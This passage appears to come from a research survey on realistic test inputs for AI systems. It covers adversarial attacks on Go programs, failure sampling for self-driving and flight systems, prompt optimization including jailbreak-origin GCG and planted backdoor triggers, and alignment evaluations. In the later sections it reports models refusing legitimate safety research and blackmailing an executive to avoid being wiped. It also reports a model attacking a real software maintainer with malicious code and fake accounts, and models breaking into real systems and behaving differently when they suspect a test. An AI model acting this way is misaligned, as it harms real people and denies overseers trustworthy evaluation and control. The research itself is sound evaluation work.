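Wang and colleagues contrast their ring attack with one that adds two moves to KataGo's game record. The altered record implies that KataGo chose a seemingly poor move on its previous turn, so the network receives a history that its own play would be unlikely to produce. In the ring attack, KataGo chooses all its own moves, so the whole history is on-policy against that opponent.

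The researchers looked for the fault in the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. This links the channels to the weakness but does not explain what they compute.

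KataGo's developer suggested a cause in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Rings are so rare in strong play that a simple but incorrect rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe would work more than 99.9% of the time. Training would then do little to correct the rule. Legal play can produce ring positions, but they almost never appeared in KataGo's training, so a reachable state can still be unfamiliar to the network.

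### Defending Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added ring positions as starting points for a small fraction of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the board more directly. The researchers trained a new adversary against each defence. With KataGo and the transformer program at 65,536 visits per move, the results were:

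| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Some training games start from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional layers helped cause the weakness, but the transformer result is evidence against this. A shortage of rings in training could still be part of the explanation, because the transformer program also learned by playing against itself.

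The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, resisting known rings did not remove KataGo's other weaknesses. A further adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped it from recapturing.

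More recent evidence on Go programs is informal. In a livestream reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves.

Training a new opponent for every agent is also slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs neither gradients nor training. It searches directly for many different settings in which an agent does badly, instead of the single worst one. When a search chooses a setting directly, no earlier play leads up to it, so someone has to check that it is a permitted start.

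### Worst failures and likely failures

An opponent trained to win can use any legal strategy, however unlikely it is that a normal player would choose it. This suits a test of what an attacker could do. Sensor noise and weather have no such purpose, so the probability of a failure matters too. If *p*(*τ*) is the probability of a trajectory *τ*, the distribution of failures is

*p*(*τ* | failure) ∝ *p*(*τ*) · 1[*τ* is a failure]

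The last factor is 1 for failures and 0 for all other trajectories. It removes the safe trajectories and leaves the failures in their original proportions.

Suppose a car can fail in two ways. A lost sensor reading makes it scrape a kerb at 5 km/h, with probability 1 in 1,000. A rare pattern of glare makes it hit another car at 60 km/h, with probability 1 in 100,000. A search for the worst failure, measured by speed of impact, returns the collision, while a search for the most likely failure returns the scrape. Sampling from the distribution above returns the scrape 99% of the time and the collision 1%.

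The most likely trajectory can also belong to the less common kind of failure. If 200 patterns of glare cause the collision, each with probability 1 in 100,000, collisions have a total probability of 2 in 1,000. The scrape is still the most likely single trajectory, but two thirds of the samples are collisions.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the problem as maximizing the likelihood *p*(*τ*) over trajectories *τ* that end in a set *E* of failure states. A solver, usually a reinforcement-learning algorithm, chooses a disturbance at every step. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator applies the disturbance, lets the system under test act, and returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred.

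The solver receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances. Probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so the reward adds their logarithms to measure the likelihood of the whole sequence. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard version, in which a run that ends without a failure also receives a penalty equal to its miss distance. If two aircraft pass 300 metres apart in one run and 100 metres apart in another, the smaller penalty steers the search toward the second run.

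*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, and found several kinds of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the system's developers, and the results also contributed to the case for certifying ACAS X.

### Sampling many kinds of failure

Finding the most likely failure reveals little about the others. The cross-entropy method is meant to represent them all with a simple probability distribution. It draws many sequences of disturbances, keeps those that come closest to failure, refits the distribution to them, and repeats. The distribution is often one bell curve or a mixture of a few, which may not match how the failures are actually distributed.

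*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simple distribution with a diffusion model. The method, DiFS, generates disturbances instead of images, and the simulator turns the disturbances into trajectories. The model takes as input a target for how close each run should come to failure.

Suppose the system under test is a lunar lander, which fails if it touches down outside its landing pad. In each round, DiFS generates 10,000 sequences of sensor errors and simulates the landings. If half of the landings are within two metres of the pad's edge or outside the pad, two metres becomes the new threshold. The model then trains on all the landings so far that met the previous threshold, and the next round aims for targets between two metres and failure. The rounds continue until the threshold counts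 as a failure.

To measure how many kinds of failure each method found, the researchers collected 1,000 true failures of each system by simulating random disturbances. Coverage is the share of these true failures that have at least one generated failure nearby. A generated failure counts as nearby if it is at least as close as the fifth-nearest true failure. The table gives averages over five repetitions for the lander and for an F-16 autopilot that should stop the aircraft from hitting the ground.

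| System | Method | Coverage | Generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 0.03 | 91% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | No failures found | 0% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.98 | 69% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 0.002 | 41% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 0.34 | 42% |

Adaptive stress testing's low coverage scores show how misleading its results would be as a survey of what can go wrong. For the lander, nine in ten of its runs failed, but those runs represented only about 3% of the true failures. The low scores are not a fault in themselves, because the method does not aim for coverage.

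The sampled failures also helped explain why the lander misses the pad. They fell into two groups, each with a roughly constant error in the lander's observed position and tilt, which made it drift. An engineer could therefore look for sensor faults that persist throughout a landing, as well as occasional large errors.

### Failures at a road junction

DiFS assumes that every run begins in the same state. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) gave the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds of two cars at a junction, so it could generate failures for different starts. The self-driving car enters from the south and receives noisy readings of the other car's position and speed. The researchers trained a separate model for each direction the other car might come from.

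| Other car comes from | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy | Failures per million random runs | Diffusion runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.80 | No failures found | 1.45 | 21% |
| North | 0.90 | 0.48 | 757 | 0.48% |
| West | 0.43 | 0.24 | 21.7 | 0.94% |
| East | 0.78 | 0.38 | 92.5 | 1.6% |

The diffusion model covered more of the true failures in every case, though it still missed more than half when the other car came from the west. When the other car came from the south, generated noise caused collisions almost 150,000 times as often as random noise did. When it came from the north, generated noise caused collisions only about six times as often as random noise after 90 hours of training, and less often than the cross-entropy method did. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes has to produce failures less often to represent more kinds of them.

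The researchers chose a noise level that would make failures common enough to study, so the collision rates are not estimates for real cars. Any such sample is only as realistic as the probabilities assigned to the disturbances. If real sensor errors persist from one reading to the next but the simulator draws each error independently, the method will assign an extremely low probability to a common fault.

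### Counterfactual states that an agent can reach

The same kind of search can explain ordinary decisions. The image generators that Olson's and Huber's teams used to make counterfactual states do not check whether any actions lead to those states. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that a definition of counterfactuals made for classifiers does not carry over to agents that act over time, because two states can look almost identical and still be many actions apart.

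Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the desired action. They score each sequence by

*L*(*A*) = *αR*(*A*) + *βF*(*A*) + *γS*(*A*)

where a lower score is better and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. The terms are:

- *R*(*A*), the reachability measure, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
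- *F*(*A*) = 1 − ∏ *p*(*a*ᵢ), where *p*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability of each action under the agent's policy. It is low if the agent would be likely to take these actions itself.
- *S*(*A*) is the probability that the sequence ends in a state where the agent does not choose the desired action, because the environment has some randomness.

Suppose an agent can open a door after collecting either a red or a blue key. The red key is one action away, but the agent would take that action with a probability of only 0.05. The blue key is two actions away, and the agent would take those with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. With a limit of 20 actions, equal weights of 1 and no randomness, the red route scores 1/20 + (1 − 0.05) = 1.00 and the blue route scores 2/20 + (1 − 0.72) = 0.38. The method chooses the blue key, which has the lower score, because a state with the red key would misrepresent how the agent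 behaves.

RACCER finds sequences by growing a tree from the current state. It repeatedly picks a promising state in the tree, tries every action there in the simulator, and scores the results. Among the states where the agent would choose the desired action, it returns the one with the lowest score.

In a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, all of RACCER's counterfactual states obeyed the game's rules, compared with 76% of those from GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method of Huber and colleagues. But RACCER found no counterfactual for about a quarter of the 500 requests. In most of these cases, a well-trained agent would never choose the requested action. For instance, the agent never needs to move left if the dragon is in the rightmost column. Finding no counterfactual is informative here, because a generated image would have suggested that the action was a realistic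 alternative.

Gajcin and Dusparic then compared the explanations in a study with 121 people. After seeing examples, participants predicted what an agent would do in new states. They were right 76.19% of the time with RACCER's explanations and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL's, a small but statistically significant difference. RACCER did not help participants choose the better agent for a given goal (53.17% against 58.62% for GANterfactual-RL), and they did not trust its explanations significantly more. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, so a grid game may have put it at a disadvantage.

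RACCER also only approximates what is likely under the agent's policy. The agents in these tests were deep Q-networks, and RACCER converts their action values into probabilities, so even an action the agent would never take gets some probability. Its counterfactual states are reachable in the simulator, but they may be off-policy.

### Simulation costs and the simulator's rules

Searching in an environment simulator takes many runs, usually without gradients to guide the search. Some methods use gradients to sample failures more efficiently, but Delecki and colleagues note that these methods require a differentiable simulator, which may not exist. Without one, a search can use only the outcomes of complete runs or steps.

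DiFS used 100,000 simulations for the lander. To check its coverage, the researchers ran two billion landings, because random noise causes a failure only about once in 1.8 million. This was equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. For the junction with both cars coming from the south, Wang and colleagues needed 707 million simulations to collect 1,028 failures. Running this many simulations is rarely practical with a slower simulator, so an engineer often cannot measure what a search has missed. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety. The cross-entropy method found none for the lander or for this version of the junction, although failures exist in both.

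A trajectory that reaches a state also proves only that the state is reachable under the simulator's rules. In Go, these can be the same as the real game's rules, which is why a person could use the ring attack on a public server. But the attack that made KataGo pass too early depended on a computer Go scoring convention, under which hopeless stones still count unless the opponent captures them. Human players usually agree to remove such stones before scoring.

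Physical simulators are less exact. In the driving tests, some of the true failures included strange sideways movements caused by how the simulated cars steered after colliding. These trajectories are reachable in the simulator and count toward coverage, but they don't show how real cars would move after a crash.

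## Realistic prompts and transcripts for language models

Unlike KataGo's opponents, who can make only legal moves, a chatbot's users can type anything, so every prompt is reachable and reachability does little to narrow a search. Researchers instead narrow it by likelihood, which they usually measure by how well a language model predicts the text. Reachability matters more when the model works as an agent, because much of what it reads comes from tools and its own earlier output.

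### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Activation maximization on images changes every pixel a little at a time, but tokens can't be changed this way because no token is only slightly different from "dog". A search can instead adjust the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The adjusted numbers usually match no token, and replacing them with those of the nearest token can lose most of the activation.

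Many current methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to make chatbots produce objectionable text. GCG represents the token at each position as a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much each replacement would raise the activation. GCG shortlists the most promising replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best prompt.

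The gradient estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping a token is a large one. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) found that replacements near the top of the shortlist improved a prompt barely more often than those near the bottom, although the improvements from those near the top were larger.

GCG also tends to return gibberish, much as an unconstrained search over pixels returns noise. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^56 different 12-token prompts, and almost none of them are natural language.

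### Activation against fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, extended GCG into a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which gives each prompt *t* the score

*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *λC*(*t*), with *C*(*t*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *f*(*t*) is the activation, *n* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the previous ones. *C* is the cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text, and *λ* sets the weight given to fluency.

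In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts after which the model Pythia-12B would predict the word "grand", and rejected any prompt that contained the word. Their *f* was the model's score for "grand" minus its score for the most likely other token, so "grand" is the top prediction whenever *f* is positive. The table shows the calculation of *L* for three of the prompts they found.

| Prompt | *f* | *C* | *L* at *λ* = 0.1 | *L* at *λ* = 1 | *L* at *λ* = 10 |
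|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds AFC, speaks during the | −0.88 | 4.04 | −1.3 | −4.9 | −41.3 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 4.75 | 3.0 | −1.3 | −44.0 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 7.30 | 4.1 | −2.4 | −68.1 |

The last prompt scores best at *λ* = 0.1, the middle one at *λ* = 1 and the first at *λ* = 10. The first is the most fluent, but the model would predict a different word after it.

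The best *λ* varies from feature to feature, so EPO searches with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In each round it makes 32 variants of each of its eight prompts, each with one token replaced by another from the shortlist. It then keeps the highest-scoring variant for each *λ*. After 300 rounds, the researcher can choose between fluent prompts with modest activations and less fluent ones with high activations.

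Random 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, have an average *C* of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a *C* below 6 as within the normal range. This range includes the prompt about Tradewinds Kona, although hardly anyone would write it.

They also used EPO on a unit in Pythia's tenth layer that responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" activated it more strongly, and a search of ordinary text would be very unlikely to find them. But these prompts show only what activates the unit most strongly, and many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, about half the maximum. Single runs were also unreliable, as the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting prompts.

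Requiring prompts to be fluent removes much of EPO's advantage over searching recorded text. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile, using 50 random directions in the model's activations at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when it could use any text, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6. EPO still takes less compute for someone who wants to study only a few features, since a scan takes the same compute for one feature as for thousands.

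### Whether fluency helps

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks for comparing such methods. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a feature from a sparse autoencoder. In another 500, the goal is to change one sentence of a story so that the model predicts a different ending. The last 10 use models with planted triggers.

The team also tested two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to write new versions of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has another language model rewrite most of the others. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, because lower values often come from repeating a word. On a small set of examples, people's ratings of fluency had a correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy.

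EPO-Inpainting produced prompts that activated 97% of 102 features in the model Gemma 2 2B more strongly than the best dataset examples did. Standard EPO did so for about 95% of the features, and GPT-4o for only 17%, even though it was given those examples and a description of each feature. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but some of the new prompts, about famous people from the past, activated it more.

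In the story tasks, EPO often reached the target by a shortcut. In one story, the goal was a sentence that would make economists call a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". EPO's sentence mentioned shingles and fever, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. In a sample of 20 stories, 8 of EPO's solutions contained the target word.

Planted triggers were much harder to find. When the trigger was the single word "flower", 5.1% of EPO's prompts contained it. EPO never recovered a trigger of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues think this is because the search gets no signal until the whole phrase is in place. They then trained a detector on examples of a different trigger, text suggesting that someone is auditing the model, and searched for prompts that activated the detector. Nearly all of those prompts produced the hidden behaviour, but the method requires examples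 of the trigger, and finding those is most of the task.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, starts from prompts that a language model has extended with likely tokens. It then improves several separate groups of prompts, so that variants of one early success do not replace all the others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT beat EPO for 78.6% of features and GCG for 70.4%. GCG beat EPO for 63.2%, whereas in ContextBench EPO had beaten GCG for 92.4%.

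The results reversed mainly because Graham and colleagues discarded prompts outside their fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues also let GCG improve six prompts independently and counted the best, whereas EPO used a similar amount of computation on more and less fluent versions of what was often nearly the same prompt.

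Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG.

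ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than either version of GCG. But ADAPT combines a better search with its own fluency penalty, so we can't tell from its scores how much fluency contributes. The test also covered only one penalty strength, and most of the 60 features came from a set weighted toward hard cases. Still, the test is direct evidence that a strange-looking prompt can explain a sparse autoencoder feature about as well as a fluent one. Fluency may help more with units like the one in Pythia, which respond to several unrelated things.

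### Fluent text and deployment text

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in deployment. That is plausible when they are compared with gibberish, but cross-entropy measures only how well one language model predicts the text. Users of a coding assistant routinely paste error logs and serial numbers and make typos such as "exmaple", all of which are hard to predict. A well-written paragraph about medieval farming has a low cross-entropy, but the coding assistant may never receive one.

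Thompson and colleagues' prompts are 12 tokens long with no surrounding text, whereas a deployed assistant usually receives a message after a long set of instructions. A unit that responds strongly to a short prompt may respond differently when the same words follow those instructions. To estimate how likely a prompt is in deployment, a researcher would need to compare it with records of what the system receives, including the instructions.

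Tool output has to meet a stricter condition than fluency. A search could produce a fluent list of the files in a folder, but if nobody ever created those files, no sequence of actions leads to that list, and an agent that has just looked in the folder might notice. As with other agents that have a memory, the whole history has to be possible, which here means the full transcript, including tool outputs.

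### Edits to a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. To find out which steps matter, researchers often insert a sentence into this reasoning and see whether the model's decision changes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the result depends heavily on where the sentence comes from.

Their main scenario casts the model as Alex, an assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers tried to prevent these threats by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern.

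They call an insertion off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it at that point. They used sentences they had written themselves, sentences from other models, and sentences from the same model's other runs. To get on-policy sentences, they resampled:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at a chosen point.
2. Have the model write the next sentence many times from there.
3. Keep the versions that express the intended idea, such as doubt, as measured by their similarity in meaning to a target.
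4. Let the model continue from those versions, and compare how often it resorts to blackmail.

Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while resampled sentences changed it much more and, for some targets, eliminated blackmail altogether. Results were similar in a second scenario, in which the model could report wrongdoing to outsiders.

The text just after each insertion helps explain the difference. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of off-policy sentences had no visible effect on that text, compared with 11% of resampled ones. But 62% to 65% of off-policy sentences shifted the model's immediate plan, close to the 67% for resampled ones. Off-policy sentences still hardly changed the final decision, so many of those shifts must have been temporary. Macar and colleagues observed that models often ignored off-policy sentences or soon wrote something that overrode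 them.

Resampled sentences might have worked better only because they were more specific to the situation. Sentences from the same model's other runs help control for this, since they have the same kind of content. They also had little effect, which suggests that a sentence has to fit the reasoning before it.

Resampling supports causal claims because the model's next words depend only on the text so far, apart from chance. If two runs share the same text up to a certain sentence, no hidden difference between them can cause both the sentence and the decision. A sentence can have a large effect when it appears but little effect on the overall rate of a behavior if it rarely appears. For example, if the model would express doubt at some point in only 2% of runs, and doing so lowers its chance of blackmail from 60% to 10%, the overall blackmail rate falls by just 1 percentage point.

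Removing a sentence is harder than adding one, because the model may restate its idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and counted the attempts. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Plans were more persistent, and removing them had a larger effect.

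The researchers measured these effects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without an idea. For statements about survival, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two about equally likely outcomes, that would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. A reader of a single transcript could easily have concluded that the desire to survive drove the blackmail. The written statements seem to have had little effect on the outcome, but the result does not rule out such a motive, since the network may represent it without writing it down.

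A mismatched history can still be useful if it isolates a cause. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint had therefore biased many small steps, which would have been hard to establish with the hint still in the prompt.

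### Scenarios that look like tests

Resampling makes the reasoning realistic, but researchers still wrote the emails to Alex. Those emails present the assistant with both a threat and the means to fight it in a single afternoon. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how closely test scenarios resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which another language model plays the user and invents the tools' output. Petri's transcripts were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. The researchers therefore studied the requests that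 Claude Code, a real coding assistant, sends to its model, and copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations.

A scenario can look like a test because of its task or its environment. A request to weaken a model's tendency to protect itself is suspicious even if every file looks authentic, and obviously fake files make an ordinary bug fix suspicious. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues started with records of Claude Code use at their own institute. They had a language model summarise the task in each record, then ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. A model that could tell the two sets of transcripts apart would have to rely mainly on differences in the environment.

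When the researchers showed models one real transcript and one from an evaluation and asked which came from the evaluation, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, although a score far below 50% would also mean that the model could tell the transcripts apart but had the labels reversed. The comparison also covers only one institute's coding work. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so when another model was the judge, the two transcripts in each pair also came from different models.

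Every model still judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real records, often because the situations were so sensitive. In 36.3% of cases where it wrote out its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that the scenario might be a test. An early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues point out that some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, and that a model's behaviour in a test may still be representative if the same task would make it equally suspicious in deployment. But nobody has real transcripts of most high-stakes tasks to check this against.

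Petri can also make a scenario seem more convincing than it is. If the model voices suspicion, the evaluator may go back to an earlier point and try again. Suppose a model voices suspicion 30% of the time and the evaluator allows two retries without changing anything. The final version contains suspicion only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed, so the researchers reported results for all the attempts as well as the last one.

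The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the researchers with their actual work, once when they asked it to format descriptions of the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals also occur outside tests.

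### Replaying a real attack

A researcher can also start from a real incident. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

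The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked only because it believed they were part of the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, a summary replaces the earlier transcript. The researchers made such a summary at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

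Starting from each edited summary, the model either continued for up to 50 turns or was asked directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

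Mythos 5 evidently took in the information in the handwritten edits but did not act on it during the task. The same edits changed its answers to direct questions, and the explicit instruction changed its behaviour. Macar and colleagues' results suggest that a model may ignore handwritten text, but that cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 did not act on the edits. The model may still give an instruction in a summary less weight than one from a user or developer.

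The model might also have noticed that the replay was a simulation, in which case continuing would have harmed nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra's results for this reason. For Mythos 5, the original incident weakens the objection, because the model called real people simulated and attacked them. Its reasons for calling them simulated were often poor. In one case, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would also have such a file.

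Five of the six other models also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, including Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint.

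A model's good behaviour in a test it recognises is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 10% of real ones, it will attack in 10% of test runs and 45% of real ones. Bad behaviour in a recognised test is harder to dismiss, because a model can mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

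Evaluators can themselves lead a model to mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models broke into other organisations' systems and tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real.

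To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The transcripts record what the models did in those runs, but they come mostly from tests and training, so they cannot be used to estimate how often customers' requests would lead to the same behaviour.

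## Keeping edited activations within the model's normal range

Researchers also edit a network's activations after giving it an ordinary input. Activation patching copies chosen activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. Ablation removes part of the activations, such as the buzzsaw feature in the CoinRun study. Such edits can show what causes a network's output, which recorded activations alone cannot. But after an edit, the rest of the network may be responding to activations that no input could produce.

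### The expected output by the wrong route

Suppose a language model has to choose between "is" and "are". It has two features, *a* and *b*, which in every real sentence are both 0 for a singular subject and both 1 for a plural one. A later unit computes *d* = max(0, *a* − *b*), so it fires only when the features differ. The model then computes

score = *b* + 2*d*

and writes "are" if the score is above 0.5. A researcher who suspects that the model uses *a* to choose the verb takes a singular sentence and copies *a* from a plural one. The table also shows what happens if she copies *b*, or both.

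| Sentence | *a* | *b* | *d* | Score | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | is |
| Plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Singular, *a* copied from plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | are |
| Singular, *b* copied from plural | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| Singular, both copied from plural | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |

Copying *a* produces "are", as she predicted, but her conclusion would be wrong because the feature affects the score only through *d*, which is zero in every real sentence. Copying *b* alone also creates an impossible pair, yet it produces "are" by the same route as a real plural. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far from the nearest real pair, so she cannot use distance to tell which edit is misleading.

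### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual activations between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless every combination of the activations' natural values is natural. For example, if the only natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), swapping their first values produces (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are unnatural.

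They then measured how far three kinds of edit move activations in Llama-based language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions, and another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in activation space to swap between two runs. The main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly how far the edited activations would have to move, on average, to match a set of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

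This doesn't invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 doesn't change the result. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, when it activates a route that natural inputs never use, such as the unit *d*.

A single steering vector can work through units the model normally uses on some inputs and through units it normally doesn't on others. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, with two kinds of input in each. Adding the average difference between the classes' activations made the network classify both kinds of B as A. For one kind, the change went through a unit that natural A inputs also activate, but for the other it went through a unit that natural inputs never activate. An edit can also seem harmless on the tested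 prompts but change the output on others, because the newly active unit combines with something else in the input.

How much it matters that edited activations stay within the model's normal range depends on the claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses a request. If an edit causes refusals, it shows that editing there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the model's own refusals work that way. Someone who only wants to control the model may find it acceptable to use a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. If a developer deploys a model with a steering vector switched on, the steered activations are the ones it will have in use.

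For claims about the unedited model, Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to keep its edits closer to natural activations. For each edit, they average natural activations that have the properties the edited one should have. They call this average *h*_CL and add a loss

*L* = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*_CL)

where *ĥ* is the edited activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. In the verb example, the target for a plural is (1, 1). Copying *a* alone gives a loss of 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, while copying both features gives −0.5, so training favours changing them together.

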